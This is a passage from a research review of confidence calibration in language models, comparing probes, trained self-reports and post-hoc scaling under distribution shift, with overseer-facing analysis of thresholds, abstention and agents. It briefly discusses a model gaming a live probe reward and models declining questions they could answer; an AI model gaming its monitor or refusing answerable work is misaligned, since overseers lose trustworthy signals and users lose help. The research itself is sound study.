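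Xi, Zhang and colleagues (*From Hidden States to Stated Confidence*, 2026) found that a probe can stay calibrated even when factual questions become much harder. They trained a linear probe on trivia, where Qwen3-14B was right 73% of the time, and tested it on EntityQuestions, where the model was right 27% of the time. The probe's expected calibration error (ECE) on EntityQuestions was 0.014, compared with 0.529 for the model's stated confidence, so the probe's average confidence was within 1.4 points of 27%. On SimpleQA, where accuracy was 7%, the probe's ECE was 0.075. On mathematics, its scores still helped separate right answers from wrong ones, but its probabilities were poorly calibrated.

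The pharmacist's model moves from mathematics to medicine, a kind of change that probes handle badly. Stacey and colleagues suggest measuring how far each input lies from the probe's training data and relying more on the answer's probability as that distance grows. For short answers, this kept the ratio at 0.57 or higher in every setting. It doesn't help with long answers, where the answer's probability is no guide either.

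### Training a model to state its probe's score

If the signal exists in the activations and only the words distort it, a developer could train the model to state it accurately. Xi and colleagues did this with Probe-SD. They sampled 20 responses to each trivia question, scored them with the probe, and replaced the confidence in each response with the probe's score. A second model discarded responses whose wording no longer fit the new number, such as "definitely true" beside a confidence of 35. They then trained the base version of Qwen3-14B on the remaining responses. At test time the model states its confidence in text, so no one needs access to its activations.

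| Method | ECE, trivia | ECE, three new sets | AUROC, three new sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original stated confidence | 0.178 | 0.542 | 0.715 |
| With isotonic regression | 0.013 | 0.274 | 0.714 |
| With Platt scaling | 0.047 | 0.294 | 0.715 |
| Trained on sampled accuracy | 0.093 | 0.227 | 0.747 |
| ConfTuner | 0.048 | 0.125 | 0.815 |
| Trained on probe scores | 0.024 | 0.113 | 0.783 |
| Trained on each question's average probe score | 0.012 | 0.099 | 0.785 |

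The probe's ECE averaged 0.056 on the new sets, which all contained factual questions. Training on each question's average probe score therefore closed about nine tenths of the ECE gap between the original stated confidence and the probe. The post-hoc corrections were fitted to the same source data. Isotonic regression was nearly perfect on trivia, but its ECE on the new sets was more than twice that of either version trained on probe scores.

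The probe's scores were better training labels than the model's success rate on each question, even though the success rate was a more accurate estimate. Xi and colleagues suggest that the model can learn to state what its activations already encode, but can only memorize differences in accuracy that the activations don't encode. They found support for this in the trained models, which fitted labels ranked by the probe more closely.

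However, a model can learn to report its confidence without a probe as its teacher. ConfTuner trains the stated number with a form of the Brier score, and it had the highest AUROC on the new sets and a slightly lower Brier score than Probe-SD. Its responses were less consistent, though. Among those that also mentioned a confidence during reasoning, 28% ended with a number more than 20 points away from it, compared with 0.1% for Probe-SD.

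Training a model on the probe's scores also teaches it the probe's errors. The probe mostly detects which questions the model can answer. Among several answers to the same question, it scored a right one above a wrong one only 65% of the time. When Qwen3-14B chose the same wrong option on a multiple-choice question regardless of the order of the options, the probe's average score was still 0.67, so neither the probe nor a model trained on its scores would catch such an error.

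Sarfati and colleagues ask whether training a model to state its internal signal would sharpen or degrade that signal. Their mathematics results show no sign of degradation, since the probe's AUROC was higher after DCPO than before. But the two models gave different answers, and the researchers fitted a new probe to each, so the comparison can't show whether training moved the signal to a different direction. If it did, a probe fitted before training would give wrong numbers afterward, even though the information was still there.

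The risk probably depends on how the developer uses the probe. In Probe-SD, the probe scores the responses once, before training begins, so training doesn't reward the model for changing its activations to raise the score. Reinforcement learning with the probe's live score as the reward would reward such changes, and the score could then rise without the answers becoming more reliable.

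## What the comparisons control for, and the test that is missing

A distribution shift can make confidence scores too high or too low while preserving how they rank answers, or it can disrupt the ranking. A developer with a few labelled answers from the target distribution can rescale the scores to correct the first problem, but rescaling cannot restore a lost ranking. In the RLCR experiments by Damani and colleagues, the self-report trained on HotpotQA became less calibrated on the six new datasets but ranked answers almost as well, with an AUROC of 0.68 compared with 0.69 on HotpotQA. The log-loss classifier became worse at ranking answers as well as less calibrated, and its AUROC fell from 0.66 to 0.58.

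The case for post-hoc scaling therefore depends on whether the ranking given by the model's raw scores stays reliable under a shift. Advocates of the other signals have to show that the rankings from those signals stay more reliable, and ECE values cannot show that.

### Separating order from size

The Brier score's terms for separation and miscalibration correspond to these two kinds of error. To derive them, sort the answers into groups that share the same confidence. In group k, let cₖ be that confidence, aₖ the share of answers that are right, and wₖ the group's share of all answers. The average squared error in the group is

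aₖ(1 − cₖ)² + (1 − aₖ)cₖ² = aₖ(1 − aₖ) + (cₖ − aₖ)²

Averaging over the groups, with A for overall accuracy, gives

Brier = A(1 − A) − Σₖ wₖ(aₖ − A)² + Σₖ wₖ(cₖ − aₖ)²

The first term depends only on accuracy, the second measures separation (also called discrimination), and the third measures miscalibration. A post-hoc map g replaces each cₖ with g(cₖ). If g never gives two groups the same number, the groups stay the same, so only the third term can change.

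AUROC also stays the same if g is strictly increasing, because p₊ > p₋ holds exactly when g(p₊) > g(p₋). Platt scaling with a positive slope and temperature scaling of a binary score are both strictly increasing. *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models* (Shen, 2026) proves that a strictly increasing map also preserves every achievable pair of coverage and error rate in selective prediction. Shen also measured prompted confidence in eleven small models. On school science questions, Platt scaling cut Gemma3-1B's ECE from 0.687 to 0.030 but left its AUROC at 0.516, so the corrected confidences were well calibrated but almost useless for finding errors.

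Temperature scaling over three or more options can slightly change how questions rank by confidence. Suppose a model assigns probabilities of 0.62, 0.19 and 0.19 to the options of one question, and 0.60, 0.39 and 0.01 to those of another. A temperature of 2 changes the top probabilities to 0.47 and 0.52, so the second question now ranks higher. Isotonic regression can also change AUROC, because it merges neighbouring scores. In Shen's study, it reduced the average number of distinct confidence levels from 20.2 to 5.3.

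On SimpleQA, RLCR had a Brier score of 0.24 and the log-loss classifier 0.53. Nearly all of this difference was miscalibration, which a map fitted on SimpleQA labels could have corrected. In the decomposition, miscalibration accounts for at least the square of the ECE, which is 0.34² = 0.12 for RLCR and 0.64² = 0.41 for the classifier. Without it, both would score about 0.12 or less.

### Why no source-fitted method has a guarantee

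Suppose a developer trains or fits a confidence method on mathematics only, and the model then answers questions about drugs. The drug answers could all be right or all be wrong without changing the mathematics data, so the method would give the same confidences in both cases, with some average m. Its ECE is 1 − m if the answers are all right and m if they are all wrong, so it is at least 0.5 in one of the two cases. Always stating 50% gives exactly 0.5 in both, so no method can improve on that worst case.

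This also applies to a trained self-report, because training fixes the model's weights before anyone grades a drug answer. The second world is far-fetched for a model trained on a lot of pharmacology, but ruling it out requires an assumption about how source and target are related. Careful studies state their assumptions. *When Models Know When They Do Not Know* (2026) says calibrated confidence should stay reliable on new data from the same distribution. Shen's method can certify an error rate above a threshold from 200 labelled questions, but Shen says the certificate is invalid under distribution shift.

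An experiment can show which signal has the steadiest relation to correctness, so that a score of 0.9 corresponds to nearly the same accuracy on the target as on the source. A signal's ECE on the target measures the change in that relation only if the signal was calibrated on the source. Otherwise, it also includes the calibration error the signal already had there. In the RLCR experiments, for example, answer-token probability was already badly calibrated on the source dataset, HotpotQA, so comparing its ECE on the new datasets with RLCR's compares a raw score with one that training had calibrated.

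### What each study compared

Researchers have mostly applied scaling and training to different signals. Wang and colleagues, who designed CalibSFT, call rescaling the standard treatment for probability-based signals and discuss post-training for stated confidence separately. The experiments on RLCR and CoCA follow the same division, and neither their main tables nor their appendices compare the self-report with a temperature or Platt curve fitted on the same source data.

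| Study | Signals compared | Post-hoc map fitted on source data | Same answers for every signal | Shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lin and colleagues | Stated confidence, true/false probability, answer probability, constant | None | Yes | New kinds of arithmetic |
| Kapoor and colleagues | True/false probability, trained and untrained | Temperature, on both | Yes | Programming |
| Damani and colleagues | Stated confidence, two classifiers, probe, answer probability | None | No | Six new sets after HotpotQA, five after mathematics |
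| Li and colleagues, CoCA | Stated confidence, outside predictor, probe, question probability | None | No | Code and facts after mathematics |
| Jin and colleagues | Answer-option probabilities, scaled or trained | Temperature, on the original model | No | School, science and medical questions after Alpaca |
| Xiao and colleagues | Outside predictors, P(True) | None (spline on target labels) | Yes | New models, and trivia after MMLU |
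| Xi and colleagues | Stated confidence, original and trained, and a probe | Platt and isotonic, on the original only | No | Three new factual sets |

Two rows come close to the direct test. Kapoor and colleagues scaled both the trained and the untrained signal, but the signal was a token probability rather than a written number, and their hardest shift had only 62 problems. Xi and colleagues found that training on probe scores gave a much lower ECE on new factual sets than either map of the original stated confidence. This is the best evidence that training can achieve more than a source-fitted map of stated confidence, but it comes from one model and one kind of question.

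Other experiments cover parts of the gap. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026), which introduced the DCPO training method, includes a baseline that resembles post-hoc calibration with many more parameters: a three-layer network that predicts accuracy from the log probabilities of the 20 likeliest tokens. *BaseCal* (2026) compares temperature scaling with its own method out of domain, but that method uses a signal from the base model, not a trained self-report. Jin and colleagues ran a second shift experiment with free-form answers, training on one set of factual questions and testing on another. Their CALM method lowered the average calibration error over four models from 0.085 to 0.067. The table of these results omits temperature scaling, so it shows only that CALM beat the uncorrected models and other training methods.

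### Confounds

A constant guess can get a low ECE if it happens to lie near the target accuracy. The correctness-only model got 63% of HotpotQA right. Based on the accuracies Damani and colleagues report, if it had stated 63% for every answer on the six new datasets, its average ECE would have been 0.24, the same as the log-loss classifier's and close to RLCR's 0.21. Its Brier score would have been about 0.26, slightly better than the classifier's 0.27 but clearly worse than RLCR's 0.21. RLCR therefore does outperform a constant guess, but mostly in discrimination.

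By the same calculation, answer-token probability averaged about 99% on HotpotQA if it was overconfident throughout, so a map fitted on that dataset would lower it towards 63%. If the map gave every answer the same confidence, the ECE on new datasets would fall from 0.42 to about 0.24. The result might be better or worse depending on how well the scores rank right answers above wrong ones. They did this well on the new mathematics sets, with an AUROC of 0.79 on MATH-500 and 0.78 on GSM8K, against 0.72 and 0.74 for RLCR, although the margins of error overlap. On SimpleQA the AUROC was 0.42, worse than chance, so an increasing map would still tend to give wrong answers higher confidence than right ones.

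A signal can also get a low ECE by being low everywhere. Li and colleagues tested question probability, which averages the probabilities a model gives to the words of the question, on a 7-billion-parameter model that got under 4% of SimpleQA questions right. The signal had an ECE of 0.03 and an AUROC of 0.53 on SimpleQA, but its ECE on GSM8K was 0.92. CoCA had a much worse ECE on SimpleQA (0.26) but ranked the questions much better (AUROC 0.66). In the Alpaca experiment by Jin and colleagues, a simplified version of CALM reduced Mistral-7B's accuracy from 59.8% to 25.8%, about the same as guessing among four options, yet the method's ECE of 0.092 was the second lowest for that model.

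These comparisons are harder to interpret when training changes the answers. On MATH-500, RLCR had an ECE of 0.19 and the log-loss classifier had 0.22, but the RLCR model got 45.4% of the problems right, while the model whose answers the classifier judged got 38.6%. If the classifier was overconfident, about seven points of extra accuracy would have more than closed the gap in ECE without any change in its confidence. Differences in the answers also affect AUROC, since some models make errors that are easier to spot.

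In the CoCA experiments, the probe appeared to rank mathematics questions better than CoCA, with an average AUROC of 0.84 against 0.71. Those averages weight four test sets equally, although two of the sets have only 30 competition problems each. On one of these, the 2025 AIME problems, the CoCA model solved a single problem, so its AUROC of 0.40 depends entirely on where that one answer fell in the ranking. Without this set, the averages are 0.79 for the probe and 0.82 for CoCA. The probe's lead in mathematics, the training subject, is therefore weak evidence that CoCA ranks less accurately there in exchange for ranking more accurately elsewhere.

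Averaging AUROC over datasets also doesn't test whether a signal gives lower confidence on subjects the model is bad at, because each AUROC only compares answers within one subject. This matters for a hospital system that applies one threshold to questions on many subjects. Pooling the datasets before computing AUROC would test whether confidence is lower on the weaker subjects. Pooling them before computing ECE would not, because overconfidence on SimpleQA and underconfidence on CommonsenseQA can cancel when answers from both fall into the same bin.

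The methods also used different amounts of data. RLCR was trained on 640,000 graded outcomes (32 responses to each of 20,000 HotpotQA questions), while Shen fitted each Platt curve on 200. Tuning also affects the results. When Jin and colleagues chose a rival training method's main setting separately for each model, its average error on free-form answers fell from 0.133 to 0.111.

A small outside predictor may do poorly because of its size and the text it is given, rather than because it lacks privileged knowledge. Damani and colleagues trained one set of classifiers on the correctness-only model's solutions and another on the RLCR model's solutions, including the written analysis of uncertainty but not the stated confidence. On a version of HotpotQA with missing paragraphs, the two sets did about equally well at 7 billion parameters, but at 0.5 and 1.5 billion the classifiers that could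 read the analysis did better.

Most of these comparisons used one source subject and models with at most 8 billion parameters, but Li and colleagues varied both the subject and the model family. When they trained a 7-billion-parameter model on programming instead of mathematics, CoCA had an ECE of 0.14 on mathematics and 0.15 on factual questions, compared with 0.22 and 0.49 for a probe. Its ranking was also better on both, so CoCA's advantage doesn't require training on mathematics. The effect of model size is harder to judge, because a larger model can look better calibrated without being any better at telling its right answers from its wrong ones. Shen found that median prompted confidence lay between 0.80 and 1.00 for every model from 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, and that calibration improved with size because accuracy rose towards that range.

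### Scaling a self-report

Post-hoc scaling can also be applied to self-reported confidence, since a stated number is a score. *Wired for Overconfidence* (2026) fitted four post-hoc maps to prompted confidence on half of a dataset and tested them on the other half. For Llama-3.2-3B on PopQA, a set of factual questions, Platt scaling cut the ECE from 0.568 to 0.008, while temperature scaling lowered it only to 0.302. Neither map can change a stated 100%, because its log odds are infinite, so the developer first has to replace it with a slightly lower number such as 99%.

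Temperature scaling needs more care when a model states probabilities for several options, because the usual formula expects logits. *Calibrating Verbalized Probabilities for Large Language Models* (Wang, Szarvas and colleagues, 2024) explains the problem. If a model states 0.99 for a positive film review and 0.01 for a negative one, treating those numbers as logits gives 0.73 and 0.27 before any scaling. The fitted temperature then has to offset this flattening. On film reviews it was 0.31, which sharpens the probabilities, although the model was overconfident. Taking the logarithm of each stated probability first avoids the problem. With this change, temperature scaling cut the ECE of Mixtral, an open model of that period, from 16.9% to 4.9% on a set of texts labelled by emotion. Fitting and testing used the same dataset.

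In Shen's test, such a correction brought one model close to its error limit after a shift but did little for another. Shen used school science questions to choose a confidence threshold meant to keep errors to 20% of the answers given, then reused it on TruthfulQA, whose questions invite common misconceptions. Gemma3-12B exceeded the limit by 12.6 percentage points with raw confidence and by 0.9 points when each dataset had its own temperature, but with the separate temperatures it answered only 35% of the questions instead of 99%. Llama3.1-8B exceeded the limit by about 30 points either way. Its confidence barely separated right answers from wrong ones on TruthfulQA (AUROC 0.519, compared with 0.640 for Gemma), so a new temperature could help little.

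Training could improve how well a model's confidence ranks its answers, but only if the trained model states enough different values. *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (2026) found that on programming questions, models trained with RLCR and DCPO gave right and wrong answers the same handful of confidence values. Its own method, CREDO, avoids this by reading the confidence from the model's output distribution instead of sampling it as text. Damani and colleagues saw less of the problem, since their RLCR model used the whole range from 0 to 1 on the new datasets. The spread of stated values probably depends on the model and the training data, and a developer can check it with a histogram.

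Hager et al. and Jenane et al. both used post-hoc maps to make their training targets. In *Adaptive Platt Scaling with Causal Interpretations for Self-Reflective Language Model Uncertainty Estimates*, Sicilia and Alikhani (2025) instead use the model's self-reflection to set the post-hoc correction. The model answers, then reflects on its answer, and a comparison of the two sets the scaling, so the correction can differ between questions. They report better calibration on difficult reasoning questions. Their analysis uses the theory of distribution shift, but applies it to the shift between a model's first predictions and its later reflections, not between source and target data.

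Luo, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction*, suggest a cleaner division of labour, although they don't present it as one. Their reward, RLSR, trains only the order. It ranks a batch of N answers by stated confidence, from r = 1 for the lowest to r = N for the highest, and gives each answer the weight

α = Σⱼ 1 / (N − j + 1), summed from j = 1 to r

A right answer earns the weight α, and a wrong answer loses it. In a batch of four, α ranges from 0.25 for the least confident answer to 2.08 for the most confident, so the most confident answer carries the largest penalty if it is wrong. The reward does not tie a stated confidence of 0.9 to 90% accuracy. Luo and colleagues report that this method achieves a better trade-off between coverage and errors than RLCR on both familiar and new tasks. A developer could use it to train a model to rank its answers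 by confidence, then fit a Platt curve to convert the confidence scores into probabilities.

### A fair test

A fair experiment would start from one fixed set of graded answers. The RLCR model's answers are a good choice, because training the answers and the confidence together seems to be part of why RLCR works. For each answer, the researchers would record the stated confidence, the average token probability of the answer and of the whole solution, and P(True). They would also train a probe on the same model's activations and an outside predictor on the same text. Repeating everything on the correctness-only model's answers would show whether RLCR training had improved the other signals too.

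Each signal would then appear in three versions: raw, temperature-scaled, and Platt-scaled, with both scalings fitted on the same held-out source questions. After HotpotQA training, scaling should change RLCR's confidences little, since its source ECE is already 0.03, but it should change token probabilities a great deal. The comparison should also include a constant confidence equal to the source accuracy and report how many graded answers each method used.

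The shifts should grow in steps and change one thing at a time. One series would keep the subject and make the questions harder, another would change the subject, and a third would change the answer format. Difficulty usually changes along with the subject, but the researchers can separate the two afterward. If the model gets 63% of the source questions right and 40% of the medical ones, they can discard wrong medical answers at random until 63% of the remaining answers are right. On average, this doesn't change the distribution of confidence among right answers or among wrong ones. Any remaining increase in ECE comes from differences in those distributions between the source and medical questions rather than from the lower accuracy.

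The last variable is the number of labelled target answers, for example 0, 10, 30, 100 and 300. With few labels, the researchers would refit only the intercept of each Platt curve, and with more they would refit the slope as well. The standard error on an accuracy near 50% is about 16 percentage points with ten labels, so the correction may do harm at first. Xiao and colleagues used about 700 labels to recalibrate their predictor on trivia. Plotting the Brier score and its miscalibration and discrimination terms against the number of labels would show how many of those were necessary, and how many labels offset each signal's advantage. If a scaled token probability catches up with the self-report after 30 labels, then training replaced 30 labels on that target. If it never catches up, the self-report contains information that the token probability lacks.

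The test sets have to be large enough to detect AUROC differences of a few hundredths. The standard error of an AUROC near 0.7 is about 0.012 with 1,000 right and 1,000 wrong answers, but about 0.18 with 3 right and 27 wrong. Several training runs are also necessary, because CALM's results on Mistral-7B varied widely between runs.

Damani and colleagues have released their code and models, so a first version of the experiment would need no new reinforcement learning. Researchers could run the RLCR model on HotpotQA and the six other datasets, record both the token probabilities and the stated confidence, and fit the calibration maps on HotpotQA alone.

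## Which signal tells an overseer that a model is out of its depth

The advocates of the four signals also disagree about what a confidence number is for. Some want a probability that a person can weigh against the harm a mistake would do, while others only want a warning that the model may be wrong. A hospital that handles thousands of queries a day needs a rule for acting on the number, and a distribution shift can make that rule unreliable without anyone noticing.

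### Answering above a threshold

Selective prediction is such a rule. The system answers if its confidence is at least a threshold t, and otherwise refers the query to a person. The overseer uses graded answers to choose t so that the selective error, the share of given answers that are wrong, stays within a limit. Suppose the hospital's limit is 5%. On 1,000 familiar queries, the model is right 800 times and its confidence is perfectly calibrated. A threshold of 0.9 meets the limit, because the system answers 600 queries and gets 30 wrong. The hospital then uses the model on a new kind of query, where it is right only 500 times in 1,000. The table shows two ways this could happen.

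| Confidence | Answers | Wrong, familiar queries | Wrong after a scale failure | Wrong after a ranking failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.98 | 300 | 6 | 15 | 150 |
| 0.92 | 300 | 24 | 150 | 150 |
| 0.70 | 200 | 60 | 160 | 100 |
| 0.45 | 200 | 110 | 175 | 100 |
| Total at 0.9 or above | 600 | 30 (5%) | 165 (27.5%) | 300 (50%) |

After the scale failure, the confidences are too high but still rank the answers well (AUROC 0.86, compared with 0.83 on familiar queries). Raising the threshold to 0.95 brings the selective error back to 5%, though the system then answers only 300 queries. After the ranking failure, AUROC is 0.5 and no threshold helps, since even at 0.98 confidence half of the answers are wrong. A map refitted on new labels would give every answer a confidence of 0.5 and refer all 1,000 queries, which is safe but saves no work.

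An overseer could not detect either failure from the system's own figures, because in all three cases the system answers 600 queries, refers 400 and has an average confidence of 0.80.

### Unfamiliar inputs, errors and decisions

Noticing an unfamiliar input, predicting an error and giving a probability fit for a decision are separate jobs. A detector of unfamiliar inputs compares a query with the source data, for example by the distance between activations. It needs no graded answers, but it can't tell whether the model's answer is right. Predicting errors requires only a good ranking. A decision also requires the right scale. If a wrong answer costs L and a referral costs R, answering has an expected cost of (1 − p)L, so the system should answer when

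p > 1 − R/L

If the pharmacist takes 20 minutes to look something up, and a wrong answer does as much harm as 400 lost minutes, the model should refer a question to the pharmacist whenever its chance of being right is below 0.95. A model that is right 73% of the time when it states 0.95 would answer questions that it should refer.

A detector of unfamiliar inputs can raise needless alarms and miss mistakes. It would flag a question about a drug approved last month, even if the prompt included the drug's leaflet, which would make the question easy. It would also miss a mistake about a common drug when the model has learned a false fact about it.

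*Beyond "I Don't Know"* (2026) distinguishes questions that have no right answer from questions that a particular model can't answer. Most tests of abstention (declining to give a definite answer) use the first kind, because the same label then works for every model. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) calls the second kind an open problem for benchmark design, since which questions exceed a model's capability depends on the model. Good results on unanswerable questions are therefore only indirect evidence that a model recognizes its own limits.

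### Training to answer and training to decline

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on 20 datasets with more than 35,000 unanswerable questions. Some questions had a false premise, some lacked a necessary detail, and others had no known answer. The researchers made some of the unanswerable mathematics problems by deleting everything before the final question. Larger models were hardly better at declining to answer than smaller ones.

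Reasoning training made abstention worse. When they should have declined to answer, two reasoning models did so 24% less often on average than the ordinary models they were built from. The drop also occurred in mathematics and science, the subjects that such training emphasizes. Letting one of the models reason for longer raised its accuracy, but its abstention stayed the same or got worse. Its reasoning often contained doubts or invented the missing details before it gave a definite answer. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) also reports that reasoning models can internally distinguish solvable from unsolvable problems but fail to decline the unsolvable ones.

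Kirichenko and colleagues compared models saved at successive stages of training and found that abstention fell after the stage that rewarded verifiable answers. The usual reward could explain this, because a guess never earns less than "I don't know". A system prompt that described when to decline improved abstention, so part of the failure was a tendency to answer rather than an inability to notice the problem.

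### How often recent models decline

Those models date from 2024 and early 2025, and some newer ones decline far more often. *FinCutBench* (2026) tests how recent a model's financial knowledge is. On 1,800 multiple-choice questions about January to September 2026, GPT-6 Astra was right 53.8% of the time when it had to choose an answer. When it could reply "I don't know", it did so 96.4% of the time, and 98.4% of its remaining answers were right. GPT-5.6 Sol declined 87.4% of the time and was right on 75.6% of the rest. Declining therefore removed nearly all of GPT-6 Astra's errors, but it also withheld many answers that would have been right.

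A model can abstain often and still fail to detect when the right answer is missing. Wilcox, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers*, gave eight models 194 questions drawn from Arctic research, each with four possible answers and an option to abstain. A second version replaced the right answer with a false one, so abstaining was the only correct choice. The last column of the table is calculated from the reported accuracies.

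| Model | Abstained, right answer available | Abstained, right answer removed | Right when it answered, right answer available |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 63.0% | 74.1% | about 92% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 36.1% | 46.9% | about 69% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 6.4% | 10.3% | about 59% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.2% | 2.1% | about 58% |

Removing the right answer raised abstention by an average of only five percentage points across all eight models. When the right answer was available, GPT-6 Astra chose it for about 34% of the questions. If it treated the other questions the same way in both versions, it picked a false answer to about two thirds of the questions it had answered correctly once the right answer was gone. It may have recognized the right answer among the options without being able to recall it. Some questions may also be faulty, since Wilcox and colleagues relied on automated checks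 and no Arctic expert reviewed the questions.

Whether frequent refusals are worthwhile depends on how bad an error is. *EarthRecord* (2026) had agents (models that use tools over many steps) answer questions about satellite images. On recognition questions that needed a map, GPT-6 Astra declined in 58.5% of runs and was right in 98.0% of the rest. GPT-6 Sol declined in 8.1% and was right in 77.9% of the rest. In 1,000 such runs, GPT-6 Astra would make about 8 errors and refer 585 questions, while GPT-6 Sol would make about 203 errors and refer 81. GPT-6 Astra is better if an error is more than about 2.6 times as bad as a referral.

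Many of these refusals did not show that the question was too hard. GPT-6 Astra declined 25 recognition questions in all three attempts, and Claude Opus 5.5 answered 12 of them correctly every time. GPT-6 Astra and two similar models typically made two or three tool calls before declining, mostly without looking at an image, and five to ten before answering. A bare refusal also leaves the model to decide how much confidence is enough. If the model states its confidence as a number, the overseer can require more for a dangerous drug than for a mild one.

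Knowing more facts does not make a model better at declining questions it can't answer. In Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026), a test of factual recall, Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, at 68%. The test's hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among all responses that were not correct, and Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest, at 4%. Claude Fable 5.1's net score was 46. If that is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, the model answered about 22% of the questions wrongly, and its hallucination rate was about 69%. The hallucination rate doesn't measure calibration, because a model that declines every question has a rate of zero.

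Calibration figures for frontier models on very hard questions are rarer. Humanity's Last Exam is a set of 2,500 expert-level questions. Scale AI computes each model's calibration error on it as the root mean square of the gaps between stated confidence and accuracy, which is never smaller than ECE computed with the same bins. The encyclopedia entry *Humanity's Last Exam* gives Scale AI's figures from 1 May 2026 as 46% accuracy and 51% calibration error for Gemini 3.1 Pro, 44% and 38% for GPT-5.4 Pro, and 36% and 47% for Claude Opus 4.7. Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 Pro thus differed by 13 points in calibration error despite having nearly the same accuracy. These models have since been superseded, and Scale Labs notes that a September 2026 version of the exam replaced some easy questions with harder ones, so figures from the two versions are not directly comparable.

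### Longer reasoning and self-review

*Reasoning about Uncertainty* (Mei, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether longer reasoning helps a model detect its mistakes. It used reasoning models from around the start of 2025 and only prompted them for confidence. More reasoning improved calibration where it also improved accuracy. On the graduate-level science questions of GPQA, accuracy rose by 10.8% and ECE fell by 5.5%. On the obscure facts of SimpleQA, accuracy rose only slightly and ECE rose by much more.

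On questions that the models got wrong at every level of reasoning, going from low to high reasoning raised ECE by 7 percentage points for o3-mini and by 2 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Because all of these answers were wrong, the increase means that the models reported higher confidence in their wrong answers. An overseer who responds to a doubtful answer by giving the model more time may therefore get the same mistake with higher reported confidence.

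Mei and colleagues also gave each model its own reasoning in a new session and asked how likely the answer was to be right. In one example, a model had dated a 1969 artwork to 1961 with 75% confidence. On review, it wrote that the date was based on guesses about the artists' lives and lowered its confidence to 20%.

A neutral request for self-review raised average ECE slightly, while asking the model to find flaws lowered it. Self-review helped o3-mini and DeepSeek R1 but made Claude 3.7 Sonnet more overconfident, nearly doubling the share of its answers with a confidence between 0.90 and 0.95. The gains do not prove that the models found real flaws, because a request for criticism could lower confidence in every answer. The study did not measure whether correct answers received higher confidence than wrong ones.

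A written explanation may also leave out the alternatives that the model would give if asked again. *SelfReflect* (Kirchhof, Füger and colleagues, 2026) measured how closely a model's summary of its possible answers matched the distribution of answers it produced. Neither reasoning nor fine-tuning enabled models to describe that distribution, but they could summarize it faithfully when the researchers sampled several answers and put them in the prompt. Reporting a single confidence number requires less than describing the full distribution, so this result doesn't contradict the gains from trained self-reports. A pharmacist who wants to know what else the answer might be should have the system sample several answers before summarizing them.

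### Confidence during long tasks

An agent may take dozens of steps before it answers, and an early warning would save most of that work. *Last Step Matters* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) asked five open models for their confidence at every step of long web-research tasks. At the end of a task, stated confidence separated successes from failures well, with an average AUROC of 0.85. Halfway through, neither stated confidence nor any measure based on token probabilities exceeded 0.60, and with 90% of the steps complete, all were still below 0.70.

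An agent's confidence partway through a run seems to predict success poorly mainly because agents change direction. Confidence in a search that the agent later abandons has little bearing on the final answer. On BrowseComp, a set of questions whose answers are hard to find online, 87% of runs contained at least one change of search direction, and the average was 8.5. After the last change, confidence predicted success steadily better. The pattern was weaker in programming, where early actions alter files and so constrain later ones. Halfway through those tasks, confidence predicted success with an AUROC between 0.66 and 0.78 for the three models tested.

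The confidence scores ranked runs well at the end but were still poorly calibrated. Average confidence was 77% halfway through and 65% at the end, both far above the success rate, and ECE was 0.46 and 0.34 respectively. The table shows precision and recall if the overseer flags every run with confidence below a threshold. Precision is the share of flagged runs that fail, and recall is the share of failures that the rule flags.

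| Threshold | Precision, halfway | Recall, halfway | Precision, end | Recall, end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.68 | 0.62 | 0.95 | 0.46 |
| 0.9 | 0.64 | 0.96 | 0.88 | 0.76 |

On average, 62% of runs failed. At these average rates, the 0.9 threshold would flag about 930 of 1,000 runs halfway through, which barely narrows the set. At the end, it would flag about 535 runs and catch 471 of the 620 failures. The other 149 failures would be among the 465 runs it doesn't flag, so about 32% of the answers given with at least 90% confidence would be wrong.

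The agent's final confidence was still useful for deciding when to try again. Li and colleagues compared an agent that restarted whenever its final confidence was below 0.9 with one that paused to reflect whenever its confidence fell below 0.8 during the task. Restarting gave higher accuracy for a similar number of steps with both models tested.

These models were only prompted for confidence, and they may have been rating their current search rather than their chance of eventual success. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) trains an agent to predict the final outcome at each step, using a proper scoring rule as part of the reward. It reports that a weak agent's confidence became a reliable early signal in several environments. *The Confidence Dichotomy* (2026) reports that trained confidence in tool-using agents carried over from a local training environment to noisy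 web searches and to mathematics. The reliance on prompting may therefore partly explain the poor early signal in web research, though training can't make an agent foresee a search it hasn't yet thought of.

### Readable reasons, audits and fresh labels

A self-report can include a reason that a person can check, such as that the model guessed an artwork's date. But the training reward determines when the model admits doubt. Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly*, trained one model to state its confidence after answering and another to write a warning marker during its reasoning when it was unsure. For the second model, a right answer earned 5 points without the marker and 3.5 with it, while a wrong answer lost 2 points without the marker and scored 0 with it.

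For an answer with probability p of being right, using the marker earns an average reward of 3.5p, and leaving it out earns 5p − 2(1 − p), or 7p − 2. Using the marker therefore earns more only if p is below 4/7, or about 57%. If an answer has a 70% chance of being right, the model earns more by leaving the marker out, however dangerous a mistake would be. A hospital that needs a warning on every answer with less than a 95% chance of being right would have to change the reward and retrain the model.

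The marker's advantage is that it appears while the system can still look something up. Combined with a probe that decided when to search for evidence, it triggered a search for 88% of wrong answers, compared with 15% before training. Of the searches it triggered, 83% were for wrong answers. The trained model was wrong about 71% of the time across six sets of factual questions, so if this test's questions were about as hard, about 71% of random searches would also have been for wrong answers.

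When a model states its confidence as a number, the overseer can choose the threshold. Guo and colleagues trained a model to do this with the same reward as RLCR. On factual questions, its expected calibration error (ECE) fell from 0.383 to 0.049, and its Brier score fell from 0.504 to 0.166. Stating the model's accuracy of 35.8% for every answer would have given a Brier score of 0.230, so the stated confidences also separated right answers from wrong ones.

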